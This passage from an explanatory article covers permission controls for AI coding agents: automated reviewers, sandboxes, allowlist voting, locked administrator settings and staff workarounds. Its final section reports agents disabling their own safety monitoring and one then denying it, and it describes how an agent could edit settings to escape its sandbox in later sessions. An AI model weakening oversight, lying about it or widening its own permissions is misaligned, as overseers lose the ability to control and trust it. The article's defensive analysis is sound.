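With manual approval, the developer would have answered all 720 requests. With Auto-review, only three reached a person. At 40 actions per session, manual approval would stop the developer about three times per session, and Auto-review once every 83 sessions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox's configuration. A team whose builds constantly need the network would send far more than 720 requests.

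The sandbox and the reviewer both reduce interruptions, but the reviewer can be wrong. If a team lets more commands run in the sandbox without a request, for instance by making a build tool's cache folder writable, it reduces interruptions without relying on the reviewer.

None of these figures shows that fewer prompts keep developers out of full-access mode. The closest evidence comes from Gusto, a payroll company. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. The reviewer denied at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode was useful without slowing people down, but it doesn't say how many denials were correct or how many engineers still use full access.

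By April, most of the tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) in the Codex desktop app at OpenAI came from Auto-review mode, and the share was growing. People were willing to use the mode, but it's unclear from this figure whether they had previously used full-access mode or answered prompts by hand.

A protection can also benefit the developer who uses it. Anthropic says people in companies who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests. Adopters may have been more productive already, so the mode might not have caused the whole increase. Still, a developer who believes the figure has a personal reason to choose auto mode, which most security controls don't provide.

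### Defaults and prices

Turning a protection on by default is one of the easiest ways to keep it on, because most people never change a default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans started in auto mode. Anthropic also stopped charging those customers for the reviewer's tokens, which removed a small financial reason to do without it. Auto-review for Codex can still add to a customer's usage because it makes extra model calls.

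The new default does little for developers who have started every session in full-access mode for months, though they need it most. Someone who had already chosen a different default might see a single question asking whether to switch, and these developers can decline it in a second.

Codex recommends giving the agent write access in folders under version control and read-only access in all others. This puts the extra inconvenience where a mistake would be harder to undo, although Git can't restore uncommitted work even in a version-controlled folder.

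### Introducing a strict control in stages

Google had to solve a similar problem with Santa, the program allowlist for Macs. According to slides by North Pole Security, maintaining such lists centrally wasn't feasible at Google's scale. Even so, most of Google's machines ran in Santa's strict Lockdown mode.

*Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes how users could vote to allow unknown programs that Santa had blocked. On a web page called Upvote, a user could read an analysis of the file by the malware-checking service VirusTotal and then vote. Once a program had enough votes, the people who had voted could run it. Anyone else still had to vote first, until the program passed a second, much higher threshold and everybody could run it.

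A mistaken vote could therefore infect only the voters' own machines. If anyone flagged the program as malware, voting stopped until an administrator looked at it.

Google then kept reducing the burden on users. Santa could take up to ten minutes to receive a new rule, so the team added notifications that cut the wait to seconds. Users could vote on all the programs in an application at once. People who built software got the compiler rule described earlier, or could apply to move from Lockdown to Monitor mode. Suh and Saltonstall advise keeping that exemption for exceptional cases. They don't report how many people asked for it, or whether voters ever approved malware.

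A presentation at MacSysAdmin, a conference for Mac administrators, describes a staged plan for introducing such a system. In that plan, the company first uses Santa in Monitor mode to record what people run. Administrators then approve the most important applications from that record, about 80% of the software, and switch on Lockdown mode. Users vote on the remaining 20%.

The same order would work for an agent's list of allowed domains. A team could spend two weeks recording which sites the agents contact, approve the ones that ordinary work needs, and only then block the rest. Developers would run into far fewer failures on the first day, when they form their opinion of the new control.

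Allowlist voting is harder to apply to coding agents. A vote can cover one exact file, which doesn't change afterward. But a rule that allows every Python command also covers scripts that no agent has written yet, so 50 colleagues' votes for it would be no evidence that the next script is safe.

### Settings that administrators can lock

OpenAI internally combines ordinary Codex settings with "requirements" that users can't override. The requirements in its published example let developers choose between two sandbox modes, read-only and workspace-write, but not full access. Others restrict web search to stored copies of pages, allow a few domains and block the text-sharing site Pastebin. Unfamiliar domains need approval.

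In the example, OpenAI has locked the outer limits, and the ordinary settings mostly make work within them easier. They turn on Auto-review and let the agent write to the `~/development` folder without asking. Because developers constantly test web servers on their own laptops, the requirements also let Codex connect to programs on the same laptop, which its network proxy would normally block.

The conveniences also add risk. If all of Ana's projects were in `~/development` and that whole folder were writable, an agent working on one project could delete the others. The protection for Git's history may not help, because OpenAI describes it as covering a `.git` folder at the top of a writable folder, and the other projects' `.git` folders would be one level down. A team could avoid this by making only the current project writable, but that would lead to more requests.

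OpenAI keeps a common baseline of rules and tests variations by team, user group or environment. The same requirements apply in the desktop app, the command line and the code editor. OpenAI also uses Codex's logs to see how often the network limits block or prompt, and where they need adjusting. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring for security controls in general, because a lack of complaints may only mean that everyone has found a workaround.

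Administrators can set a company-wide default mode in Claude Code or switch auto mode off. The default only determines how a session starts. Developers can change modes with Shift+Tab, so a company that wants to prevent full access also has to forbid the full-access mode.

How hard a locked setting is to bypass also depends on where it is stored. OpenAI can deliver requirements from its servers, through Apple's device management or in a file on the laptop. Many developers have administrator rights and may be able to edit a local file. Having to do so deliberately will be enough to deter most staff.

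### When a lock sends people elsewhere

Locked settings apply to only one product, so a developer who finds Codex too restricted can install another company's agent, use a personal laptop, or paste the code into a chatbot. The security team then can't log the developer's use of AI or limit it. Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed an employee who carried two company laptops because the locked one wouldn't do everything the job required. The paper warns that people in this position may travel with only the less restricted laptop and use it for everything.

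It also describes the longer-term effect of hard technical limits that a company refuses to change. They may well prevent workarounds, but they cause resentment, and resentful staff resist the next measure too. Eight interviewees said they had reported security problems and nothing had happened. Sasse lists further reactions to burdensome security, such as not taking a company laptop or leaving the organisation.

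This evidence is about passwords, memory sticks and file filters. Nobody knows how many developers have moved to an unapproved agent because of a locked setting, partly because people who do it have reason to keep quiet. The incentive to get around restrictions is stronger with agents than it was with memory sticks, since an unrestricted agent can save a developer hours and takes a few minutes to install. A program allowlist can block some unapproved agents, but not one that runs as a Python package.

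Leaving everything to the developer isn't a good answer either, because much of the harm from a full-access session may fall on others. In the compliance budget, people give a lot of weight to the burden a control places on them personally. If an agent deletes Ana's uncommitted work, the loss is hers, but deleting the production database also harms her colleagues and customers, whom she may not have considered when she was annoyed by a prompt.

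A company has a strong case for stopping developers from changing the sandbox's outer limits and for keeping production tokens off laptops, because these measures protect people who had no say in the risk. The case for dictating how a developer reviews changes within a single project is weaker, since reverting to an earlier Git commit can undo most of the damage.

Each lock also needs a quick way to get an exception, or developers will bypass it without approval. If a developer needs Docker, which doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, the team can supply a virtual machine with Docker the same day. Letting the developer turn off the sandbox would be quicker, but it would also remove the limits on every other command.

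### Keeping the settings out of the agent's reach

Agents can also switch protections off. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported in October that, according to OpenAI, agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

An error-prone agent may change a protective setting that blocks a build just as it would fix any other bug, without any motive of its own to weaken the protection. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to complete tasks "creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle".

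Codex's sandbox normally keeps the workspace's `.codex` folder read-only. It also protects Ana's personal settings, because they are in her home directory, outside the workspace. Full-access mode removes both protections. An agent could then edit her personal settings so that her next session also starts without a sandbox, even if she had meant to go back to the safe mode.

Requirements delivered from a company's server close most of this gap, because the agent can't expand the permitted modes by editing Ana's files. They should also address the saved rule mentioned earlier that let Codex start a second copy of itself without approvals or a sandbox, since the second copy is subject to the same requirements. On a laptop without central management, Ana can get part of the benefit by changing the agent's settings herself, in a terminal the agent doesn't control, and never starting the agent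 from an administrator's account.
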